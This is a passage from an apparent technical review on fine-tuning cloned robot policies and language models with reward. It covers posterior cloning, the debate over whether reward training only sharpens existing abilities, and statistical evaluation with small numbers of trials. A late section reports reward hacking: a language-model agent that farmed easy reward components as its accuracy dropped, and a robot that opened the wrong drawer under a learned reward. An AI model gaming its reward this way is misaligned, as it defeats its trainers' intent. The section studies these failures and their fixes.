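1. Make K new datasets by drawing recordings at random from the original, with replacement. Each new dataset repeats some recordings and leaves out about a third.
2. Train a simple network on each dataset to predict the demonstrator's action.
3. At each recorded observation, measure how widely the K predictions scatter, and in which directions.
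4. Train a diffusion policy on the original recordings. Each time a recording comes up, add fresh noise with the same scatter to its action.

If the dataset contains many similar recordings, leaving some out hardly changes the predictions, so the networks agree and the added noise is small. If only one or two recordings show a situation, the networks disagree, and the policy learns a wider spread of actions there. This method doesn't require reward. A single setting multiplies the noise, and a value of 1 usually worked well. Much larger values lowered success both before and after fine-tuning.

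The noise follows a bell curve centered on the recorded action, so it is better at finding variations of a motion than a different strategy. It may do harm when demonstrators use two incompatible strategies. If half of them grasp the cup by the handle and half by the rim, some networks in the ensemble will predict actions closer to one grasp and some closer to the other. The noise then stretches along the line between the two grasps, and some of the altered actions may grasp neither the handle nor the rim.

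### Experiments with posterior cloning

The largest test used 16 simulated kitchen tasks from Libero, with 25 demonstrations of each. Wagenmaker and colleagues used each method to train one policy on all the tasks, then ran each policy up to 2,000 times per task. They trained a scorer on the successes and failures and used it to pick the best of 32 sampled actions at every decision.

| Training method | Success before fine-tuning | Best-of-N after 1,000 attempts | Best-of-N after 2,000 attempts |
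|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Cloning with uniform noise | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Posterior cloning | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

The three policies started out almost equally good, so their initial success rates didn't predict how much each could improve. Uniform noise also helped, but less. Wagenmaker and colleagues tried several noise levels and reported the best, so poor tuning doesn't explain why it helped less.

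The advantage shrank with more demonstrations per task. For best-of-N on the Square task, the researchers trained on all 300 of the mixed-skill robomimic demonstrations, and posterior cloning reached 56.8% against 54.4% for ordinary cloning. When they fine-tuned on Square with DSRL, which learns to choose the clone's starting noise, posterior cloning did much better with 30 demonstrations, but all three methods did equally well with 50. The theory predicts this, because the ensemble's networks differ less as the data grow, and posterior cloning turns into ordinary cloning.

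DPPO changes the clone's parameters, so it could in principle discover missing actions by itself. But it needed only about half as many samples to reach 75% success on Square when it started from a posterior clone.

Wagenmaker and colleagues recorded only ten demonstrations on a real robot arm, all of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. They then ran each clone 100 times per task to train a scorer.

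| Task | Ordinary clone | With best-of-N | Posterior clone | With best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put corn in pot | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Pick up banana | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

If the two final policies for a task were equally good, posterior cloning would still lead by at least this much about 1% of the time on the corn task and 5% on the banana task. The researchers also tried several settings for each method and reported the best, so the success rates are probably a little high.

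A wider clone could help in two ways. It might collect more informative attempts for training the scorer, or it might simply offer the scorer better actions to choose from. Best-of-N makes it possible to separate these, because one policy can collect the attempts and another can supply the candidates. Wagenmaker and colleagues tried all four combinations on Lift, the block-lifting task:

| Policy that collected the attempts | Candidates from the ordinary clone | Candidates from the posterior clone |
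|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clone | 68.1% | 82.7% |
| Posterior clone | 29.4% | 81.3% |

The whole gain came from the candidates. When the posterior clone supplied them, it made no real difference which policy had collected the attempts. The 29.4% success rate is surprising because the ordinary clone succeeded about 70% of the time without a scorer. Perhaps a scorer trained on widely spread actions can't judge the small differences between an ordinary clone's samples. The result comes from a single task, and it can't be applied to DSRL or DPPO by separating the two roles, because in those methods one policy has to both collect the attempts and supply the candidates.

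Posterior cloning restores actions that the recordings missed by chance, but it isn't designed to find actions that the demonstrator would never take, such as D, the shorter swinging motion. After ten recordings of the cup decision, the posterior gives D a probability of 1/15 only because ten recordings are too few to rule it out. It gives the same probability to E, which drops the cup. After 1,000 recordings, D's probability falls to about 0.1%. The more clearly the recordings show that the demonstrator avoids an action, the less often posterior cloning tries it, even if that action is the best one.

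### Borrowing actions from other situations

*TMRL* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the noise in posterior cloning can also make the robot dither instead of committing to a different movement, because the noise is independent from one step to the next. The paper's method adds the noise to the policy's observations. If the noise makes objects hard to distinguish, the policy will sometimes reach for a different one, using a complete movement that someone demonstrated.

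During training, the policy receives observations and instructions with varying amounts of noise added, along with the noise level. It behaves like an ordinary clone when there is no noise, but at the maximum level its input carries no information, so it samples from all the actions in the dataset. At levels in between, it mostly uses actions from similar situations. Hong and colleagues proved that the difference between the policy's behaviour in two situations is at most proportional to the distance between the situations divided by the amount of noise. Fine-tuning then trains a second policy to choose the clone's starting noise, as in DSRL, and the amount of noise added to the observation.

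TMRL was tested on tasks that the demonstrations did not cover. In one simulated task, a robot had to move a cube from unfamiliar starting positions. Ordinary and posterior clones never succeeded, however many attempts they had, and fine-tuning them with DSRL hardly helped, while TMRL reached a success rate of nearly 100%. On a real robot that had to put a toy sausage in a pot, the original policy reached for a carrot almost every time. The fine-tuned policy used a lot of noise while reaching, which let it go for the sausage, and much less after grasping it. On three real tasks, TMRL raised success to nearly 100% within an hour, while DSRL with an ordinary clone learned almost nothing.

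This is a harder test than the one posterior cloning was designed for, and the real-robot comparison did not include posterior cloning. Posterior cloning did help in the banana experiment, where the object was also new. It varies actions near those recorded in the same situation, whereas TMRL brings in actions recorded in other situations. Those actions can be dangerous, and Hong and colleagues say that TMRL needs a safety filter or a model that predicts consequences before anyone can rely on it.

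An engineer can also try to keep rare actions from disappearing during cloning. Sun and colleagues found that long training narrows a robot policy, so they suggest stopping earlier. To decide when, they sample several actions for each held-out observation and look at the whole range of errors, from the sample closest to the demonstrator's action to the typical one, because judging a policy by its closest samples alone would stop training too soon. They also trained a generative model to produce extra pairs of observations and actions. Policies trained with these pairs added to the data kept a high chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts, and their ordinary success rate did not fall.

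### Does reward training go beyond the starting model?

Widening a clone before fine-tuning would matter less if training with reward could find missing actions on its own. In the unicycle experiment, the vehicle learned to brake to a stop, which its demonstrator never did, but only when the researchers added exploratory bumps to its commands. For robots, whether training finds missing actions often depends on the method. Adding corrections to the clone's actions can produce ones the clone would not, but steering its noise cannot, as *From Prior to Pro* (2026) also notes.

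In a language model, every response has some probability from the start, so the method doesn't determine whether reward training teaches the model new ways to solve problems. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether it does or only makes models better at producing solutions they could already find, an effect known as *sharpening*.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the most influential case for sharpening. It compared models before and after training with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a final answer is correct or code passes its tests. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter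 original model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

The researchers offered three further pieces of evidence:

- On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, nearly every problem that the trained model could solve was also one that the original model could solve.
- Solutions from the trained model had low *perplexity* under the original model, meaning that their tokens were, on average, ones it was likely to produce.
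- Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model raised its success rate at every number of attempts, so the test can detect new abilities when a model gains them.

The perplexity result is weaker than it looks because it covers only two problems and because an average over tokens can hide an idea the model would rarely produce. If one decisive token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in 10,000 and the rest have ordinary probabilities, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1%. The comparison with a stronger model is more convincing, but it shows only that these reward-trained models gained less than a model with a good teacher.

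The newest evidence for sharpening comes from tasks where a model uses tools over several turns. Many researchers expected reward training to matter more there, since ordinary text contains few examples of such behaviour. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, tested 14 pairs of original and fully trained models on three benchmarks. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the largest Gemma 4 model changed as follows over 128 attempts per task:

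| Outcome | Original model | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 0.0% of tasks | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeds | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeds | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Training made the model reliable on about a quarter of the tasks, but the share on which it never succeeded more than tripled. The original model overtook the trained one after about three attempts. For the smallest Gemma 4 model, the original version still had not overtaken the trained one after 128 attempts.

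Oh and colleagues also report a positive "sharpening tax" in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The tax measures how much less a trained model gains from extra attempts, not whether it solves fewer tasks. A model that solved 90% of tasks at the first attempt and never improved would have a positive tax relative to one that rose from 10% to 85%, even though it solved more tasks at every stage. The companies also haven't published their full training methods, which include more than reward training, so we can't tell from the study how much of the narrowing comes from reward.

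### Evidence that training adds solutions

One objection to this measurement is that a model that makes hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, the trained models scored higher at every number of attempts.

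Lucky guesses can't explain all of these results, however. Yue and colleagues read the models' solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each had solved, 25 per model. The original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its problems, and the trained model to 23. They found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Another reply is that the total hides gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total number solved fell.

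They explain this by noting that training typically samples only eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the model's success rate is probably around 1/8, which makes its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts almost 100%. Training further on that problem makes the model more reliable but can't increase the number of problems it can solve within 256 attempts. It can also narrow the model's behaviour so that it no longer solves some other problems. Only problems on which all eight attempts fail could increase the number solved.

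Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight of its attempts were wrong. On two benchmarks, it then solved more problems in 256 attempts than the original model did. Training on such problems can only make the wrong answers less likely, which shifts probability towards answers the model hasn't tried. The researchers' full method weights each problem by how much it could still add. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, with REINFORCE as the standard method.

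| Benchmark | Original model | REINFORCE | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The main achievement of weighted training is avoiding the usual losses. It also raised first-attempt success on all four benchmarks. The evidence for an overall expansion is weaker, because three of the gains are close to zero and the fourth is three extra problems out of 30. All the results come from 7-billion-parameter models trained on a single set of problems.

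According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL's developers argue that prolonged training can let a model solve problems that the original model doesn't solve even with extensive sampling. The puzzles on which ProRL kept its lead give this some support, but Wu and colleagues, who ran that comparison, generally found that training preserves the range of problems a model can solve more than it expands that range.

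The effect of reward training also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* applied reward training directly to a partly trained language model and raised its success on grade-school mathematics at both one attempt and 32. When the same model first went through supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning, reward training raised success at one attempt but not at 32. With more than 32 attempts, the partly trained model might still overtake its reward-trained version, but the result fits the robot experiments, in which cloning removed options that fine-tuning could have used.

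The evidence on tool use is divided. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites work that varied both the number of attempts and the amount of interaction allowed in each. That work found that reward training could take a model past its original limits. The finding doesn't directly contradict Oh and colleagues, who compared the results of companies' complete training programmes.

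The studies suggest that standard reward training adds some solutions but usually loses more. The losses are better documented because they appear across many models and tasks. Most of the reported expansions depend on a change to the standard recipe, such as longer training, a different starting point or more weight on unsolved problems. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), this is because reward is not informative on problems the model never solves unless training has some outside structure, such as a sequence of easier problems.

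### What would count as a new action

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* also proposes testing whether a trained model solves problems that the original could not solve in the same large number of attempts. If it does, training has extended the model's limits. This is a sensible starting point, but the result depends on the number of attempts. A model that fails 256 times in a row may still have a success rate as high as 1.2%. At a true rate of 0.1%, it has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 attempts without any training. Some problems will therefore look newly solvable by luck, so researchers should retest the original model as well as the trained one. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise warns against treating success over many attempts as a perfect measure of what a model can do.

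The original model also needs to be tested with a prompt and tool-call format it can use. Oh and colleagues gave their original models a simple prompt and a more lenient way to call tools. On BFCL, a test of tool use, this raised the average success rate over 32 attempts from 15% to 49%. Without these changes, many abilities that the original models already had but couldn't express in the required format would have looked like results of training.

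Whether a solution is new can also depend on whether one looks at its steps or at the whole. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will probably all fail. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time. The complete solution looks new, although every step in it was already common. Some researchers describe the gains from reward training as new combinations of existing skills. The difference between a new skill and a new combination may not matter to a user who can make only a few attempts, but it matters to someone deciding what to do next. More reward training can improve a combination of steps that already occur, while a step that never occurs has to come from another source.

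To judge whether a fine-tuned robot policy uses a new action, an engineer has to compare the policy with both the clone and the demonstrator. If ten recordings miss A and the fine-tuned policy uses it, A is new to the clone but not to the demonstrator. D would be new to both. To show that fine-tuning had found D, the engineer would have to check that it appears in neither the recordings nor a large number of the clone's samples from the same situation, and that it earns more reward than A when the robot carries it out.

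## Checking whether the fine-tuned policy beats its demonstrators

A policy can improve a great deal on its clone and still do worse than the people who recorded the demonstrations. To see what fine-tuning has achieved, an engineer needs five scores, all from the same starting positions and on the same measure. For the cup, they might look like this:

| What the engineer scores | Expected reward |
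|---|---|
| Demonstrator, on average | 0.60 |
| Clone | 0.60 |
| Clone of the best 70% of demonstrations | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 0.85 |
| Demonstrator's best method, A, every time | 0.90 |

This fine-tuned policy beats the average demonstration by 0.25, but filtering the data would have achieved about half of that gain without practice on the robot. The policy also scores below the demonstrator's best, so its score is not evidence of a new action. A score of 0.95 would be evidence of one, because only D earns more than 0.90.

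The recordings may overstate the demonstrator's success rate, since researchers often keep only the successful attempts. An operator who fails one time in five then seems to succeed every time. It is fairer to have the operators repeat the task under the policy's time limit and to count every attempt.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) collected 396 human runs on the same robot that ran the policies. The task was to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The main measure is the average time per object, with an unrecoverable failure counted as 240 seconds. For example, if a person always takes 10 seconds per object, and a policy takes 20 seconds for 90% of objects but drops the other 10% and can't recover them, the policy averages 42 seconds, or 24% of human speed. The best of four publicly available policies was about seven times slower than the human operators.

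ACT ranked third by average time but first by its chance of beating a randomly chosen human time, so an engineer should choose the measure before seeing the results.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) kept conditions equal by running every policy once from each starting position, in random order, before moving on to the next position. A change in the lighting was then unlikely to favour one policy. The evaluators did not know which policy was running, and they restored each scene by matching the camera view to a stored image. Other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-world attempts and disagreed with 2.3% of the success labels. That rate is low, but in a set of 20 trials a single wrong label changes the success rate by five percentage points.

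### Held-out loss and the choice of checkpoint

The cloning loss on held-out demonstrations can't replace these trials, because it measures only resemblance to the demonstrator. Even for clones, it doesn't reliably predict success. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared held-out scores with 930 real attempts at picking up a ball and dropping it in a basket. With 200 demonstrations, the ranking of five kinds of model by error in their predicted actions was almost the reverse of their ranking by success. The kind with the lowest error, a diffusion policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. Part of the reversal arose because the models were scored over different lengths of time.

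The diffusion policy failed mainly by not moving: in 96% of attempts, the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this fault, because the person in them always moved. Cutting the idle moments from the start of the training demonstrations raised success from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, a change the held-out scores didn't predict.

The same study shows why an engineer should train each method more than once. Four training runs of SmolVLA, a pretrained robot model, used the same 200 demonstrations and ended with held-out errors within about 1% of each other. In ten attempts each, the resulting policies got the arm moving 2, 3, 6 and 10 times. An engineer who trains each method only once could easily mistake a lucky run for a better method.

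Still, among attempts in which SmolVLA moved the arm, models with lower held-out error succeeded more often. *RACE* (2026) identifies another weakness of the averaged loss: it penalises deviations from which the robot could recover. The paper proposes scoring the size of each deviation against successful reference attempts.

Choosing which saved version of a policy to use raises the same problem. Mandlekar and colleagues found that both the version with the lowest held-out loss and the last version did 10% to 100% worse than the best one. It therefore makes sense to test several versions on the task, but the best version's score will be partly luck, as with the robomimic scores. If ten fine-tuned versions all succeed 60% of the time, the best score from 20 trials each will average about 76%, and an equally good clone that gets only one set of trials will seem 16 points worse on average. Testing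 the chosen version again on fresh attempts removes this bias but requires another 20 trials.

### What twenty trials can show

The real-robot trials of posterior cloning by Wagenmaker and colleagues used 20 attempts per policy, which is typical of the field. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to judge such counts. On the corn task, best-of-N succeeded 5 times with the ordinary clone and 13 times with the posterior clone, 18 successes in 40 attempts. If those 18 successes fell at random among the 40 attempts, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 2.5% of the time. That figure is the p-value. The same calculation for the other counts gives:

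| Comparison | Successes out of 20 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Corn, ordinary or posterior clone, with best-of-N | 5 and 13 | 0.025 |
| Banana, ordinary or posterior clone, with best-of-N | 10 and 16 | 0.10 |
| Corn, ordinary or posterior clone alone | 3 and 7 | 0.27 |
| Banana, ordinary or posterior clone alone | 2 and 4 | 0.66 |
| Corn, posterior clone before and after best-of-N | 7 and 13 | 0.11 |
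| Banana, posterior clone before and after best-of-N | 4 and 16 | 0.0004 |

Chance alone would usually produce a gap as large as the one between the clone that succeeded four times and the one that succeeded twice. Only the last result is beyond reasonable doubt on its own. The corn result of 5 against 13 passes the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is one of four comparisons between the two kinds of clone. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, to 0.0125, and none of the four passes. Pooling the two best-of-N comparisons gives 15 of 40 against 29 of 40, with a p-value of 0.003, which would be strong evidence if the researchers had planned to pool them.

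Smaller differences need far more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, each policy needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For success rates of 60% and 70%, this gives 353 trials per policy, and Gao and colleagues give 356. With 20 trials each, the worse policy would match or beat the better one about 31% of the time.

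Starting both policies from the same positions reduces the number of trials needed, because an easy start then helps both equally. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference, while the formula above gives about 80 trials per policy for success rates of 60% and 80%. The size of the reduction depends on how often one policy succeeds and the other fails from the same start.

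If an engineer responds to a promising but uncertain result by running more trials and testing again, a false positive becomes more likely. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches raises the chance of one to about 14%. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test that accounts for repeated checks and lets the engineer stop the trials as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

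A later method, by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, also accepts partial credit. It starts with a value of 1 and updates it after each pair of attempts:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big[1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Here r is each policy's score between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the expression in brackets averages at most 1, and X has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check X after every pair and declare the new policy better once it reaches 20. With ξ = 0.5, X would reach 20 after eight pairs in a row in which only the new policy succeeded.

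Partial credit reduces the number of trials needed because two failed attempts can still differ in how far they got. On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that used only success and failure.

Completion times also contain more information than success rates. Arkhangelskiy compared the full distributions of times and distinguished two pairs of policies with 25 to 30 runs per object, but could not distinguish the two best policies. Detecting a five-percentage-point difference in success rate would take 600 to 1,500 paired runs. Each run included many placements, so the saving in robot time may be smaller for other tasks.

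### Rewards that rise for the wrong reason

Fine-tuning pushes the policy toward whatever scores well, including mistakes that the reward overrates. In the unicycle experiment by Pfrommer and colleagues, the reward model overestimated the reward for unfamiliar actions, and correcting this required new attempts.

A language model's reward can also rise while its answers get worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose hand-built reward gave separate points for searching, citing sources, following the required format and being correct. The agent learned to collect the easier points. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training, its reward rose to about 0.50, while the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct ones fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that work with images whose reward likewise rose while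 an independent score fell.

The success rate can rise too, which hides the problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward from Robometer, a model that judges success from camera images and the instruction. Training raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the simulator supplied the true outcome as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

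Robometer had passed the usual accuracy check, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures achieved little, which made them easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why both outcomes grew. Before training, successes had an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. The remaining failures must therefore have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt earned the average for its type, a penalty strength of β = 0.5 would change the policy as follows:

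| Outcome | Average reward | Before training | Predicted by the formula | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 0.64 | 17% | 30% | 27% |
| Opens the wrong drawer instead | 0.61 | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% | 48% |

β is chosen here to roughly match the gain in success, so the useful prediction is that both outcomes grow together. Any mistake that scores higher than the attempts it replaces becomes more common, even if real successes score higher still.

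The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials of each kind, success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2%. Policies trained on the true outcome reached 20.0% success and 10.0% wrong-drawer failures.

An engineer can check for this before training by running the clone, labelling its mistakes and comparing their average rewards. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts for the check, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would grow in all nine of their studies, though they made two of the predictions after training. It covers only mistakes that the clone already makes and that someone thought to label.

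A stronger KL penalty only slowed the growth of these failures, so the reward had to change. Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original place in the simulator, then rendered the images again and rescored them, so opening the wrong drawer no longer raised the reward. Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, an increase that could be due to chance. The method requires a simulator that can move objects back, but no human labels.

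### What fine-tuning can lose

Performance can collapse soon after fine-tuning starts, because the value estimate is based on few attempts and may be too high for actions that don't work. The drop is often temporary, as it was for the residual policies of Xiao and colleagues and for RECAP on the box task, and a single early test would have made both methods look like failures. Testing at regular intervals shows whether the policy is recovering, and an engineer who keeps the original clone can return to it if the policy doesn't recover.

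Mixing the clone's earlier successes into each training batch, as Xiao and colleagues did, limits the damage but leaves less room for new experience.

Fine-tuning can also remove alternative strategies without lowering the success rate. A robot that always pushes a block clockwise may do well until something blocks that side. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, argue that standard methods often converge on one high-reward behaviour because nothing in the objective preserves the others. They give the policy a random code z at the start of each attempt and train a classifier q to guess the code from the states the robot visits. The reward becomes

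$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big[\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big]$$

With two equally likely codes, the bonus is 0.69λ if the code can always be identified from the robot's movements, and zero if both codes lead to the same behaviour. The policy therefore gets a larger bonus by keeping two distinguishable strategies. In the reported experiments, this preserved more variety than standard fine-tuning, with equal or better success. The method adds a training stage to discover the strategies and a weight λ to tune. If λ is too large, the policy may keep a poor strategy just because it is different.

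The clone may have lost the demonstrators' variety of strategies before fine-tuning began, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues found in all seven of their simulated tasks. Counting the strategies in the demonstrations, the clone and the fine-tuned policy shows whether strategies were lost during cloning or fine-tuning.

A policy that does many tasks can get worse at some while being fine-tuned on another, because the tasks share parameters. Its score on the fine-tuned task doesn't measure this decline, so the engineer has to retest it on the others. Small tests give limited reassurance, since Gao and colleagues calculate that even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 83%.

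Mixing demonstrations of the other tasks into training can reduce forgetting, but it uses computing time and requires keeping the old data. Leaving the clone's parameters unchanged, as DSRL and best-of-N do, avoids forgetting but limits the robot to actions the clone can already produce.

Fine-tuning removes some good habits because nobody thought to reward them. People usually set a cup down gently without being told to, and a clone copies this. Suppose the clone is gentle 95% of the time, and a rougher motion earns 0.1 more reward because it is faster. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.02, the best policy would be rough 89% of the time. With β = 0.2, it would be rough only 8% of the time, but the same penalty would limit the original cup policy's reward to 0.74.

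Luo and colleagues measured a side effect of this kind even when the reward was the true outcome, which depended only on the middle drawer. In some attempts the robot also pulled the upper drawer further open, and training with this reward raised the share of such attempts, successful or not, by 5.0 percentage points (95% interval about 0.6 to 9.6).

The direct remedy is to penalize force, jerky motion or disturbing other objects, but someone has to think of each penalty, and a heavy one can make the robot slow or hesitant. Recording these quantities separately for the demonstrator, the clone and the fine-tuned policy helps engineers find the habits worth protecting. If the fine-tuned policy puts the cup down twice as fast but hits the table three times as hard, they can decide whether that counts as beating the demonstrator.
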